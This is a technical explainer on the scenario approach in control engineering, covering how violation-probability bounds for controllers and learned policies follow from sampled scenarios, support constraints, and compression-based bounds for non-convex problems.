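# Scenario-optimization guarantees for learned policies: bounding the probability of constraint violation

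## What does a scenario guarantee say about a policy?

The scenario approach is a body of theory from control engineering, the field that designs rules for how machines regulate their own behaviour. An engineer collects a finite sample of situations and chooses a design that works in all of them, and the theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the design will fail in a new situation. The design may be a handful of controller gains, the weights of a neural network or the composition of a portfolio. The engineer does not need to know how likely each situation is, or to set data aside for testing. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, call this last point the distinctive feature of the approach. It matters most for trained policies, because training pushes a policy to succeed on the same data that the engineer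 wants to cite as evidence for it.

### A drone in the wind

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. For a small drone flying down a walled corridor in gusty wind, the policy sets the thrust of the rotors based on the drone's position and speed. A list of d numbers, θ, determines the policy's behaviour. These numbers could be a few gains in a classical controller or perhaps millions of weights in a neural network. In scenario optimization, the decision is the choice of θ.

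A scenario, w, is one sampled instance of whatever is uncertain. For the drone, it is the full history of the wind during one flight. If wind is the only source of chance, θ and w together determine the flight, and a function f(θ, w) can score it. The score is equal to the clearance the drone must keep minus the smallest distance it kept from any wall. The constraint is f(θ, w) ≤ 0, so a positive value means that the drone came too close to a wall at least once.

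The violation probability of a policy, or its risk, is the probability that a fresh wind makes it break the constraint:

V(θ) = P{ w : f(θ, w) > 0 }

Here P is the distribution of wind histories. The definition of V comes from *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) and has barely changed since. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural-network controllers, with the policy as the decision and a recorded disturbance as the data point. V is the probability that a flight violates the constraint, so a flight that passes one centimetre too close to the wall counts the same as one that crashes into it, and three close passes in the same flight count as one violation. An engineer who cares about severity has to build it into f.

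Nobody has to write down P to use a scenario guarantee. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, stress the difference between assuming that some distribution governs the situations and knowing which one. Scenario theory doesn't require knowing the distribution, so its bounds are "distribution-free", but it does assume that the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same P that will produce the winds of future flights. A later section examines this strong assumption.

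### The chance constraint and its sampled substitute

Suppose the designer wants the drone to use as little energy as possible, a cost J(θ), and can tolerate a violation on a small fraction ε of flights. The natural way to write this is

minimise J(θ) subject to V(θ) ≤ ε.

Optimisation theorists call this a chance-constrained problem, and it dates from work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. It is usually very hard to solve, because computing V for a single θ means integrating over every possible wind history, under a distribution the designer rarely knows. An optimiser would have to repeat that calculation for each θ it tries.

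Calafiore and Campi point out that a chance constraint can also make a problem nonconvex, even if each single wind history imposes a convex constraint. This matters because solvers are fast and dependable on convex problems, where the straight line between two allowed decisions contains only allowed decisions. Suppose there are only three wind histories, all equally likely, and ε is one third. A decision is then acceptable if it copes with at least two of the three. The acceptable set is the union of three regions, one for each wind history the designer might neglect, and the midpoint between two decisions from different regions may lie in none of them.

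Requiring safety in every possible wind removes the probability from the problem, but it leaves infinitely many constraints and can be far too cautious. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which the goal is to minimize x, which must be at least 1,000,000 in situations with a total probability of one in a million and at least zero in all others. The smallest x that satisfies every constraint is 1,000,000, but it falls to zero if the allowed probability of violation, ε, is anything above one in a million.

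The scenario program is a way around both difficulties. The designer draws N wind histories w₁, …, w_N at random, from a simulator or from flight records, and solves

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, w_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is an ordinary optimisation problem with finitely many constraints. If J and f are convex in θ, as they are for some suitably parameterised linear controllers, standard software solves it. They are not convex for neural networks, and the theory had to be extended to cover that case. Random draws are also more practical than a regular grid of test winds. A grid with ten values for each of 50 gust strengths has 10⁵⁰ points, whereas the number of random scenarios that the bounds require does not depend on how many quantities describe a wind.

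Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, work through a control problem of this form, in which a random disturbance acts on a linear system whose actuator has limited strength. They simulate the system under N sampled disturbance histories and look for the controller that minimizes the worst-case size of the output over those histories without exceeding the actuator's limit in any of them.

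*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) has an example even closer to the drone in the corridor. In it, a drone has to carry a payload across a valley with obstacles, in weather described by 900 random parameters, and the researchers ask on what share of days it can succeed. They too start from a chance-constrained problem, judge it very hard to solve, and use samples instead. But they allow a different flight plan for each day's weather, which the operator observes before take-off. The drone in the corridor has a harder task, because the same θ must work in every wind.

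Engineers had long sampled constraints as a rule of thumb. In 2005, Calafiore and Campi proved that, for every convex problem, the solution of the sampled program would violate only a small share of the unsampled constraints. They applied the idea to controller design in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). The early bounds required many scenarios. In the 2005 paper, a linear problem with two variables needs 19,999 scenarios for an ε and a δ of 1% each. In 2008, Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gave the tightest possible bound for convex problems in general. With ten variables, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, it requires 2,942 scenarios, compared with 8,675 under the 2006 bound.

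### Two probabilities in one sentence

The certificate for the drone guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the risk V(θ_N) is at most ε, where θ_N is the solution of the scenario program. The confidence and the risk are probabilities over different things, and readers easily confuse them.

ε concerns future flights. The policy is finished, θ_N no longer changes, and a new wind arrives. An ε of 1% means that at most one flight in a hundred, in the long run, brings the drone too close to a wall. It does not make a hundred flights safe: at a risk of exactly 1%, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred independent flights is 63%. Nor does it limit the risk in any particular kind of weather. If storms make up 1% of the wind distribution, a policy that hits the wall in every storm and never otherwise has a risk of exactly 1%, and the certificate is true of it.

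δ concerns the data. θ_N depends on which winds happened to turn up in the sample, so V(θ_N) is itself random until the designer has drawn them. An unlucky draw might contain N calm days, or, as Campi and colleagues remark, even the same scenario N times over. A policy fitted to such a sample may have a risk far above ε, and the certificate then puts no limit on how far. δ bounds the probability of a draw that bad.

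The confidence is the probability, before the sample is drawn, that the design will succeed. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) describes it as an "a priori probability". It is not a share of flights, nor the probability, given the data in hand, that this particular drone is unsafe. Once the sample is drawn, V(θ_N) is a fixed but unknown number that either exceeds ε or does not, and assigning a probability to its exceeding ε would require a prior belief about V.

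Campi and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulation in which they predicted the severity of a disease from a simple test. They drew the narrowest straight band that contained the data of 100 patients, and counted a new patient who fell outside the band as a violation. They had chosen the distribution of patients themselves, so they could compute each band's true risk of a violation exactly. They repeated this with 1,000 fresh sets of 100 patients. The risk varied between sets but never exceeded 11%. The exact probability of drawing a set whose band has a risk above 11% is 0.00077, which is the δ in the certificate "risk at most 11%". The spread of the risks stayed the same when they used a quite different distribution of patients.

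In practice, designers make δ small enough to ignore. Values as low as 10⁻¹² are common, according to *On Repetitive Scenario Design*. This is practical because the required N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but in proportion to 1/ε. For instance, Campi and colleagues design a noise compensator for an imperfectly known system from 5,206 sampled versions of it, with ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

### Clean runs, before and after tuning

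The arithmetic is simplest for a policy that owes nothing to the data. Suppose the designer has settled on θ and only then flies the drone N times, in independent winds, without a single violation. If the risk were V, each run would be clean with probability 1 − V, and all N of them with probability (1 − V)^N. For any policy with a risk above ε this is less than (1 − ε)^N. So if N is large enough that

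(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ,

a policy with a risk above ε has a chance of less than δ of getting through, and after N clean runs the designer can state "V ≤ ε" with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5% the smallest such N is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. A confidence of 99.9999% takes 1,375 clean runs. Lowering ε to 0.1% at the original 95% takes 2,995.

Solving the same inequality for ε gives the bound 1 − δ^(1/N), which is close to 3/N at 95% confidence. People who test robots and learned policies routinely use this bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and at 5.8% after 50. These bounds are sobering because many robot experiments stop there. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the evaluation of policies trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to bound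 the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. A later section covers the longer formula needed when some runs fail.

All of this holds only if the policy is fixed before the winds are sampled. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) states this condition in passing, with a solution already fixed and validation scenarios independent of it. If the policy is chosen after the winds are seen, the inequality does not bound its risk. For example, a policy could store 299 recorded winds with a safe flight path for each, recognise them from the first gusts, and fly into the wall in any other wind. It would complete all 299 runs without a violation, but if winds vary continuously, so that no history repeats exactly, its true risk would be 100%.

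Ordinary tuning gradually creates a similar problem. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 settings of the gains on the same 299 winds, and every setting has a true risk of 2%. A given setting passes all 299 runs with probability 0.98²⁹⁹, or about 0.24%. If different settings fail on unrelated winds, the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is 91%. The engineer keeps a setting that passes, applies the formula, and reports a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The true risk is 2%, so this procedure has a 91% chance of producing a false claim.

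Experiments with trained agents show the gap on a larger scale, though they measured game performance rather than constraint violation. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned a video game on between 100 and 16,000 generated levels and then played new levels from the same generator. Even those trained on 16,000 levels did noticeably worse on the new ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested more games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Each level corresponds to a scenario, and solving 299 training levels would have been very weak evidence about performance on a new one.

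One remedy is to collect fresh runs after the tuning has ended, as Calafiore and Campi suggested for checking a finished solution. This works only as long as the engineer leaves the policy unchanged afterwards, so the fresh runs cannot also be used to improve it. If the engineer studies the failures, adjusts the gains and tests the policy in the same winds again, those winds have become training data.

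Another remedy is to account for the search in the bound. If the designer lists M candidates before seeing any data, the probability that at least one with a risk above ε passes all N scenarios is at most M(1 − ε)^N. With 1,000 candidates instead of one, the N needed to bound the risk at 1% with 95% confidence rises from 299 to 986, which is manageable. But gains and network weights vary continuously, so M is infinite and the bound is useless.

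Scenario theory covers this case, in which the same data are used to choose among infinitely many decisions and to prove the guarantee for the chosen one. The band around the 100 patients shows how much this reuse weakens the guarantee. A band with a risk of 11%, drawn before seeing any patients, would contain all 100 with probability 0.89¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000087. For the band fitted to the patients by adjusting three numbers over a continuous range, the probability of a risk above 11% is 0.00077, which is about ninety times larger but still tiny. It stays this low because only a few of the 100 patients, those on the edge of the band, determine the band.

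## Why do a few constraints decide the bound in convex problems?

Only three of the 100 patients determine the narrowest band around them all. Removing any one of those three would allow a narrower band, but removing any one of the other 97 would leave the band unchanged. A scenario whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, and the guarantees for convex problems all start from a limit on the number of support constraints.

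### At most d support constraints

A function is convex if the straight line segment joining any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A scenario program is convex if J, the cost, is convex in θ and f is convex in θ for each scenario. The convexity of f keeps the line segment between any two allowed decisions inside the allowed set. The program is still convex however irregularly f varies with the wind.

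Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints, regardless of N. The proof is by contradiction, and it is easiest to follow with two variables and a linear objective to minimize. Suppose there were three support constraints. Removing any one of them would allow a decision with a lower objective value, which violates that constraint but satisfies all the others. This gives three decisions, one for each constraint. We can move each one in a straight line towards the actual solution until all three have the same objective value, slightly below the solution's. By convexity, each still satisfies every constraint except possibly the one removed to find it.

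Decisions with the same objective value lie on a line, so one of the three points lies between the other two. Both outer points satisfy the one constraint that the middle point might violate, so by convexity the middle point satisfies it too. The middle point therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than the supposed optimum, which is impossible. With d variables, the same contradiction arises from d + 1 points in a space of d − 1 dimensions.

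### From a count to an average risk

This limit leads to a bound on the average risk. Suppose the drone's designer draws N + 1 winds, fits the policy θ_N to the first N and holds out the last. The probability that the held-out wind breaks the constraint, averaged over all possible draws, is the expected risk of θ_N.

Next, solve the program again with all N + 1 winds. If the last wind is not a support constraint of this larger program, leaving it out changes nothing. θ_N is then also the solution of the larger program, and it copes with the last wind. So the last wind can cause a violation only if it is one of the support constraints, of which there are at most d. The winds are i.i.d., so their order carries no information, and each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have come last. The chance that a support constraint came last is therefore at most d out of N + 1:

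E[V(θ_N)] ≤ d/(N + 1).

For the band around the patients, this gives 3/101, or about 3%. The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the scenarios are interchangeable.

In 2005 Calafiore and Campi turned the average into a certificate using Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds ε with probability at most m/ε. The resulting requirement is N ≥ d/(εδ) − 1, which gives the 19,999 scenarios for two variables. It is very wasteful for small δ. With two variables and ε still at 1%, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would take two trillion scenarios.

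### The theorem of 2008

Campi and Garatti replaced this step with a bound on the whole distribution of the risk. For every convex scenario program in d variables,

P{ V(θ_N) > ε } ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i},

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With d = 1 it shrinks to (1 − ε)^N, the formula for clean runs of a policy fixed in advance. For two variables and an ε and δ of 1%, the requirement drops from 19,999 scenarios to 662.

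The core of the proof concerns problems that, with probability one, have exactly d support constraints. Campi and Garatti call these problems fully supported. Take such a problem, solve it with only d scenarios, and let F be the distribution of the resulting risk. Now draw m scenarios instead, with m at least d. Some set of d scenarios supports the solution, and there are C(m, d) equally likely candidates for that set. The first d scenarios are the right set exactly when the solution they produce alone satisfies the other m − d. If that solution has risk v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^{m−d}. Since the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one,

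C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − v)^{m−d} dF(v) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Only one distribution satisfies all of these equations, F(v) = v^d. The winds and the shape of the constraints have dropped out entirely. With N scenarios, the probability that the risk exceeds ε is then

C(N, d) ∫_ε¹ (1 − v)^{N−d} d·v^{d−1} dv,

and repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem.

Other convex problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the solution until it touches the boundaries of d constraints. The ball's risk follows the same formula as the risk of the solution to a fully supported problem. Any scenario that rules out the solution at the ball's centre also rules out the ball, so the solution's risk cannot exceed the ball's.

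"Exact feasibility" in the title of the 2008 paper means that the theorem holds with equality for fully supported problems. For these problems, the risk follows the same Beta distribution, with mean d/(N + 1), whatever P is. This is why the risks of the patients' bands had the same spread under two quite different populations. The equality also means that nobody can improve the bound for convex problems in general using only N, d and ε. The risk of a particular policy can still differ from ε.

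Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in a plane. The narrowest straight strip that contains them all has three parameters and always three support points, so the confidence that it misses at most 1% of the distribution is exactly 1 − δ, with δ about 10⁻⁵. The smallest disk that contains the points also has three parameters, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can be enough to determine it, so for the disk the confidence is at least 1 − δ. The previous bound, from 2006, limits the probability of missing more than 1% to 48.4 for either shape, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

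The theorem requires that, for every finite set of scenarios, some θ satisfies all the constraints and exactly one such θ has the lowest cost. If several decisions tie for the lowest cost, a fixed rule, such as choosing the one closest to the origin, makes the solution unique. If the cost can keep falling as θ goes to infinity, the theorem bounds the probability that a solution exists and is too risky.

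A further condition, non-degeneracy, requires the support constraints alone to reproduce the solution. Duplicate scenarios can violate this condition. If the two worst winds in the sample are identical, removing either one leaves the solution unchanged, so neither counts as a support constraint, yet the solution depends on having at least one of them. This rarely matters for continuous quantities like wind speed, but it can when scenarios come from a short list of possible faults. In degenerate problems the bound is no longer exact, but it still holds as an upper bound, which Campi and Garatti show by shifting every constraint by a small random amount and letting the shifts shrink to zero.

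### Ten gains and a thousand winds

Suppose the drone has a linear controller with d = 10 gains, parameterised so that the program is convex, and the designer samples N = 1,000 winds. The expected risk is at most 10/1,001, or about 1%. To get a certificate, the designer sets the binomial sum equal to δ and solves for ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 2.92%. Making δ ten times smaller raises ε by about a third of a percentage point, to about 3.23%.

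The gap between 1% and 2.92% is the allowance for unlucky samples. If the problem is fully supported, the risk has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so most designers who follow this procedure will have a policy much safer than its certificate guarantees. A designer can't tell from the certificate whether their policy is one of these. A policy fixed beforehand that had no violations in the same 1,000 winds would have a bound of 1.14% at δ = 10⁻⁵, so using the data to choose ten gains makes the bound about two and a half times as large.

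With ten variables and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 10% takes 285 scenarios, 1% takes 2,942 and 0.1% takes 29,513. At ε = 1%, tightening δ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises N only to about 4,450, while going from ten variables to a hundred at the original δ raises it to about 14,800. A simpler formula, which Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use for their controller, shows all three effects at once:

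N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

It errs on the safe side, asking for 4,303 scenarios where the exact calculation asks for 2,942.

### Dropping scenarios to gain performance

A policy that copes with every sampled wind may be more cautious than the designer wants. One freak gust in the sample can force the drone to fly slowly in all weather. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the designer to drop r of the N scenarios after seeing them, and to solve the program with the rest. Any rule for choosing them will do, provided that the final solution violates all the dropped scenarios. The risk then stays below ε with confidence 1 − δ if

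C(r + d − 1, r) · Σ_{i=0}^{r+d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ δ.

Each dropped scenario adds one term to the sum, as an extra variable would. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the freedom to choose which scenarios to drop after seeing the data.

One example fits a strip around a cubic curve, with five variables and 2,000 data points. A strip containing every point is 6.08 units wide and has a certified risk of at most 1.7%. Greedily removing 10 points reduces the width to 4.32 and raises the bound to 3.1%. After 90 removals, the width is 2.06 and the bound is 9.7%. The example includes ten such strips, each with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so all ten bounds hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, and a user can compare all ten before choosing one.

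The last strip misses 4.5% of the sampled points, and its bound is more than twice that. Part of the difference comes from allowing for the choice of which points to remove, which adds a leading factor to the formula. For 90 removals and five variables this factor is about three million, but it raises the bound only mildly because the bound depends on δ only through log δ. Without the factor the bound would be about 8.4%, and Campi and Garatti prove that no bound valid for all convex problems and all removal rules can be lower than that.

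As the number of scenarios grows, the share that the designer may drop approaches ε. In a one-variable example from the same paper, keeping all of 15 scenarios and dropping the worst 93 of 552 both have about a 3.5% probability of producing a risk above 20%. But the average risk is 6% in the first case and 17% in the second, so the larger sample lets the designer use most of the tolerance to lower the cost. How much the cost falls depends on the removal rule. Campi and Garatti can relate the resulting cost to the best achievable cost only if the designer removes the best possible set of r scenarios, and finding that set is usually impractical.

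### When d is large

Recent control designs can have so many variables that the required number of scenarios becomes a burden. Zieglmeier and colleagues' predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It predicts from recorded trajectories instead of a model, adds sampled sequences of its past prediction errors to each forecast, and requires the output to stay within its limits for every sequence. The program is convex, but it has one free variable for each overlapping segment of the recording. With 200 segments, an ε of 5% and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the formula above requires 8,553 scenarios at every planning step.

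Zieglmeier and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more conservative than predictive control with a model, and report that far fewer scenarios gave satisfactory results in simulations of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system. Those results are encouraging, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a run with fewer scenarios than it requires. The guarantee also concerns new draws from the stored prediction errors, so it applies to future operation only to the extent that the stored errors resemble future ones.

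The actual number of support constraints is often well below d. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, simulated two problems with 400 variables and 1,000 scenarios. The 2008 theorem allows a mean risk of 40% for problems of this size, but the actual risks tended to be lower in both. The task was to find the lowest corner point that lies above all 1,000 sampled points in each of 400 coordinates. The highest sampled point in each coordinate fixes that coordinate of the corner, and a point that is highest in several coordinates counts as only one support constraint. If the coordinates were independent, the average number of support constraints would be about 330 and the mean risk about 33%.

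Current software therefore counts the scenarios that determine the solution rather than relying on d. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first user-friendly toolbox for convex scenario programs. The user enters the objective and constraints and uploads a file of scenarios. The program solves the problem and selects the scenarios with non-zero multipliers, since these may determine the solution. It solves the problem again with only those scenarios to check that the optimum is unchanged, then tries to remove them one at a time. If a scenario whose constraint is at its limit turns out to be redundant, the program warns that the problem is degenerate. Finally, it converts the count into a bound on the risk, using a later theorem based on observed complexity.

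Scen-Opt also allows the solution to violate scenarios instead of dropping them, with a penalty proportional to the size of each violation. This adds one slack variable per scenario, so the number of variables exceeds N and a bound based on d would guarantee nothing.

Neural networks usually have the same problem. For a policy with 10,000 weights trained on 1,000 winds, the binomial sum covers every possible number of heads from 0 to 1,000 and therefore equals 1, so the theorem only says that a probability is at most 1. Certifying a risk of 1% would take more than a million winds.

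A larger sample would not make the argument apply to a network, because the network's training problem is not convex and may have more than d support constraints. Campi and colleagues give an example with two variables and six scenarios. Each scenario is a tent pitched somewhere along a line, and the goal is to find the lowest point that is not inside any tent. That point lies in the widest gap between tents. If the tents are spaced fairly evenly, removing any one of them opens a wider and deeper gap, so all six are support constraints. With N tents, all N could be support constraints. The 2008 proof uses d only as a limit on the number of support constraints, so a guarantee for networks needs another way to count the scenarios on which the trained policy depends.

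## How does the guarantee extend to non-convex problems?

Without convexity, the designer may not know in advance any limit on the number of support constraints, as the tents show. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) gives this as one reason engineers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems. Such problems are also often degenerate, so the support constraints alone may not reproduce the solution. And a solver may stop at a local optimum, which is better than nearby decisions but possibly worse than distant ones.

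Researchers first looked for other limits on the number of scenarios needed to determine the solution. For problems that would be convex if some variables did not have to be whole numbers, they proved that (d₁ + 1)·2^(d₂) − 1 scenarios are always enough, where d₁ is the number of continuous variables and d₂ the number of whole-number variables. With one continuous and eight whole-number variables, this limit is 511, which is too high for a useful guarantee from 1,000 scenarios.

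Campi, Garatti and Ramponi do not use a limit fixed in advance in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (2018). The designer first solves the problem, then looks for a small subset of the scenarios that leads to the same decision, and finally uses the size of that subset to bound the risk. Campi and Garatti had already introduced this order of steps, called "wait-and-judge", for non-degenerate problems.

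### Solve first, count afterwards

Suppose that k of the N scenarios, used alone, lead to the same decision as all N. The 2018 theorem states that with confidence 1 − δ the risk is at most

ε(k) = 1 − (δ / (N·C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)) for k < N, and ε(N) = 1.

If N = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction in the formula is about 1.2 × 10⁻²², because there are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five scenarios out of 1,000. Its 995th root is about 0.951, so the bound on the risk is about 4.9%. With k = 3 it would be 3.9%, and with k = 11 it would be 7.7%.

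The proof resembles the earlier argument about a designer who lists M candidates before seeing any data. Here the candidates are the decisions that the designer's method would produce from each subset of k scenarios. Each candidate is produced without the other N − k scenarios, so they can be used to test it. A candidate with a risk above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). Since there are C(N, k) candidates, the probability that any of the bad ones passes is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k). Setting this equal to δ/N for each k from 0 to N − 1 gives the formula, and the probabilities of a false claim then add up to at most δ.

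The argument doesn't depend on convexity or the number of variables, so it also covers problems with no geometry, such as estimating how likely a biologist is to find a new species. The biologist catches N insects at random and lists their species. One insect of each species is enough to reproduce the list, so k is the number of species. If 1,000 insects belong to 11 species, the probability that the next insect belongs to an unseen species is at most 7.7%, with the same δ of 10⁻⁶. If every insect belonged to a different species, k would be N and the bound would be 100%.

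The drawback of this generality is that the designer doesn't know in advance how many scenarios will be enough for a given ε. If the first certificate is too weak, the designer can collect more scenarios and solve again, but each further certificate adds its own δ to the bound on the probability that at least one is false.

### Is a local optimum enough?

The 2018 theorem requires the decision rule, the procedure that turns scenarios into a decision, to meet two conditions. The decision must satisfy the constraint in every scenario, however many there are, and the same scenarios must always lead to the same decision. A solver that starts from a random point can meet the second condition if the designer fixes the random seed before seeing the data.

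Campi and colleagues explicitly allow numerical algorithms that return suboptimal solutions, so their theorem also covers local optima. But the subset counts only if the algorithm returns exactly the same local optimum when the designer runs it on that subset.

One test of the method was a control problem with eight successive inputs, each a whole number between −5 and 5, that had to bring a system with two state variables close to zero. The matrix describing the system's behaviour was uncertain, so the program sampled 1,000 matrices and chose the inputs that minimised the largest final deviation across them. In this minimax problem, a violation means that a new system ends up further from zero than the worst one in the sample. The largest deviation in the sample was 0.0257, and three of the 1,000 matrices were enough to reproduce the solution. The certificate therefore gave a probability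 of at most 3.9% that a new system would deviate further, whereas the limit known in advance, 511 matrices, had given no useful bound. In 100 repetitions with fresh samples, the number of matrices that were enough to reproduce the solution was always between 3 and 7, the bound on the probability was never above 5.91%, and every bound held.

Neural networks usually fail the reproduction test. A network trained on 999 winds will generally have slightly different weights from one trained on all 1,000, no matter which wind is left out, so k equals N and the bound is 100%. Pick-to-Learn, the subject of the next section, avoids this by changing how the training algorithm receives its data.

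### Finding a small subset

A simple way to find k is to remove each scenario in turn and solve the problem again. If the decision stays the same, the scenario stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This requires N further solutions, which may take too long if each one takes hours. For optimisation programs solved exactly, the result is a subset from which no single scenario can be removed without changing the decision. Other decision rules may need several passes.

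Such a subset need not be the smallest, because removing scenarios in a different order might have led to a smaller one. Finding the smallest can require searching all subsets, of which there are trillions even for k = 5. The theorem holds for any subset that reproduces the decision, so a larger subset still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. A designer who finds 11 scenarios where five would have been enough reports a risk of at most 7.7% instead of 4.9%. The same applies to Scen-Opt, the toolbox for convex programs, where according to Wooding and colleagues the computed k can exceed the true complexity if the problem is degenerate.

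In a convex problem, the designer can usually search for support constraints among only the active constraints, which are at their limit at the solution. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) warns that this shortcut can fail in non-convex problems. In the tent example, only the two tents on either side of the lowest free point touch it, but all the tents are support constraints. A designer who counted only active constraints would report k = 2 and claim a bound that the theorem does not justify.

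### Tighter bounds for stable rules

The 2018 formula is rather loose. For a convex problem with five variables and the same N and δ, the binomial formula gives 2.3%, less than half the 2018 formula's 4.9%. Campi and colleagues show with an example that no theorem as general as theirs could match the convex bound. In the example, each scenario is a random point on a circle, and the decision must lie on the circle's side of the tangent at every point. The decision is the point farthest from the centre that meets this requirement and lies where two tangents cross. Two scenarios always determine the decision, but in simulations with N = 10 the risk exceeded a given ε more often than the convex theorem allows for d = 2.

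The circle example breaks the convex bound because its rule is unstable. A rule is stable if adding a scenario that the decision already satisfies leaves the decision unchanged. In the example, an extra tangent can create a new crossing point farther out, and the rule then selects that point even though the old decision satisfies the new constraint. Exact optimisation with a fixed tie-break is always stable, convex or not, because an extra constraint can only remove options. A local solver may be unstable, since an extra constraint can lead it to a different local optimum. The 2018 bound still applies to such a solver, but the tighter bounds may not.

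In 2019, Garatti and Campi proved both lower and upper bounds on the risk given k, assuming stability and non-degeneracy. For example, if 330 of 1,000 scenarios determine the solution, the risk lies between about 26% and 40% with 99.9% confidence. In their two simulated problems with 400 variables, the spread of the risk was quite different, but in both the risk stayed close to the value predicted from the observed k. They later showed in *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) that the main wait-and-judge results still hold without convexity.

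Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, removed the non-degeneracy condition from the upper bound by treating the problem as data compression. A compression scheme picks a subset of the data from which the same decision can be rebuilt, an idea that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. The new bound requires the scheme to satisfy preference, which means that if the scheme does not pick a given subset of a dataset, it still will not pick that subset after one more data point is added.

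For example, suppose each scenario is the speed of the strongest gust on one day, and the scheme keeps only the highest speed. Given gusts of 10 and 12 metres per second, it keeps 12. Adding a gust of 15 makes it keep 15, and adding a gust of 8 changes nothing. No addition can make it keep 10, so the scheme has preference. Now suppose the scheme keeps only the second-highest speed. Given 10 and 12, it keeps 10, but adding a gust of 15 makes it keep the 12 it had rejected, so it lacks preference. A designer who needs the second-highest speed can restore preference by keeping the two highest.

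For a stable rule whose decisions satisfy every scenario, choosing the smallest subset that reproduces the decision ensures the preference property, as long as a fixed order breaks ties between subsets of equal size. The theory also covers decisions that fail on some scenarios in the sample. The complexity k is then the size of the compressed subset plus the number of other scenarios on which the decision fails, so eight kept scenarios and three further failures give k = 11. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) applies wait-and-judge results to non-convex programs that relax constraints in this way.

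Under preference, the bound ε(k) is the solution of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N) · Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k).

The first term of the sum, with m = k, is 1. Keeping only that term gives the 2018 formula, so all the improvement comes from the other terms. For N = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, those terms lower the bound from 4.9% to 2.9%.

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) gives a short proof that explains these terms. The proof follows the compression as the dataset grows from m scenarios to m + 1. If the scheme picks a subset of the larger dataset that excludes the new scenario, then by preference it had already picked the same subset from the smaller one. A scenario on which the decision fails always changes the choice, so a subset whose decision has a risk above ε remains the choice after each new scenario with probability below 1 − ε. The 2018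 proof also multiplies these probabilities, but it treats every subset of k scenarios as if it were certain to be chosen at the start. In fact the scheme picks only one subset at each size m, so the probabilities of all the possible choices add up to 1. Using this fact at every m from k to N − 1 produces the sum in the equation.

Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that this bound can fail with probability arbitrarily close to δ, by constructing a compression scheme with preference whose data are random numbers between 0 and 1. A certificate that is lower for every k would therefore need some assumption beyond preference.

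### When a limit on k is known in advance

Some non-convex problems have a useful limit on k. Suppose a policy must satisfy q constraints of the form g(θ) + h(w) ≤ 0, each with its own g and h. The scenario w shifts each constraint up or down without changing its shape. Only the largest sampled value of each h matters, so at most q scenarios determine the decision, however irregular the functions g are. In *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues study a related class of problems in which the decision and the uncertainty enter the constraints separately. They derive limits on k that the designer can compute before solving the problem.

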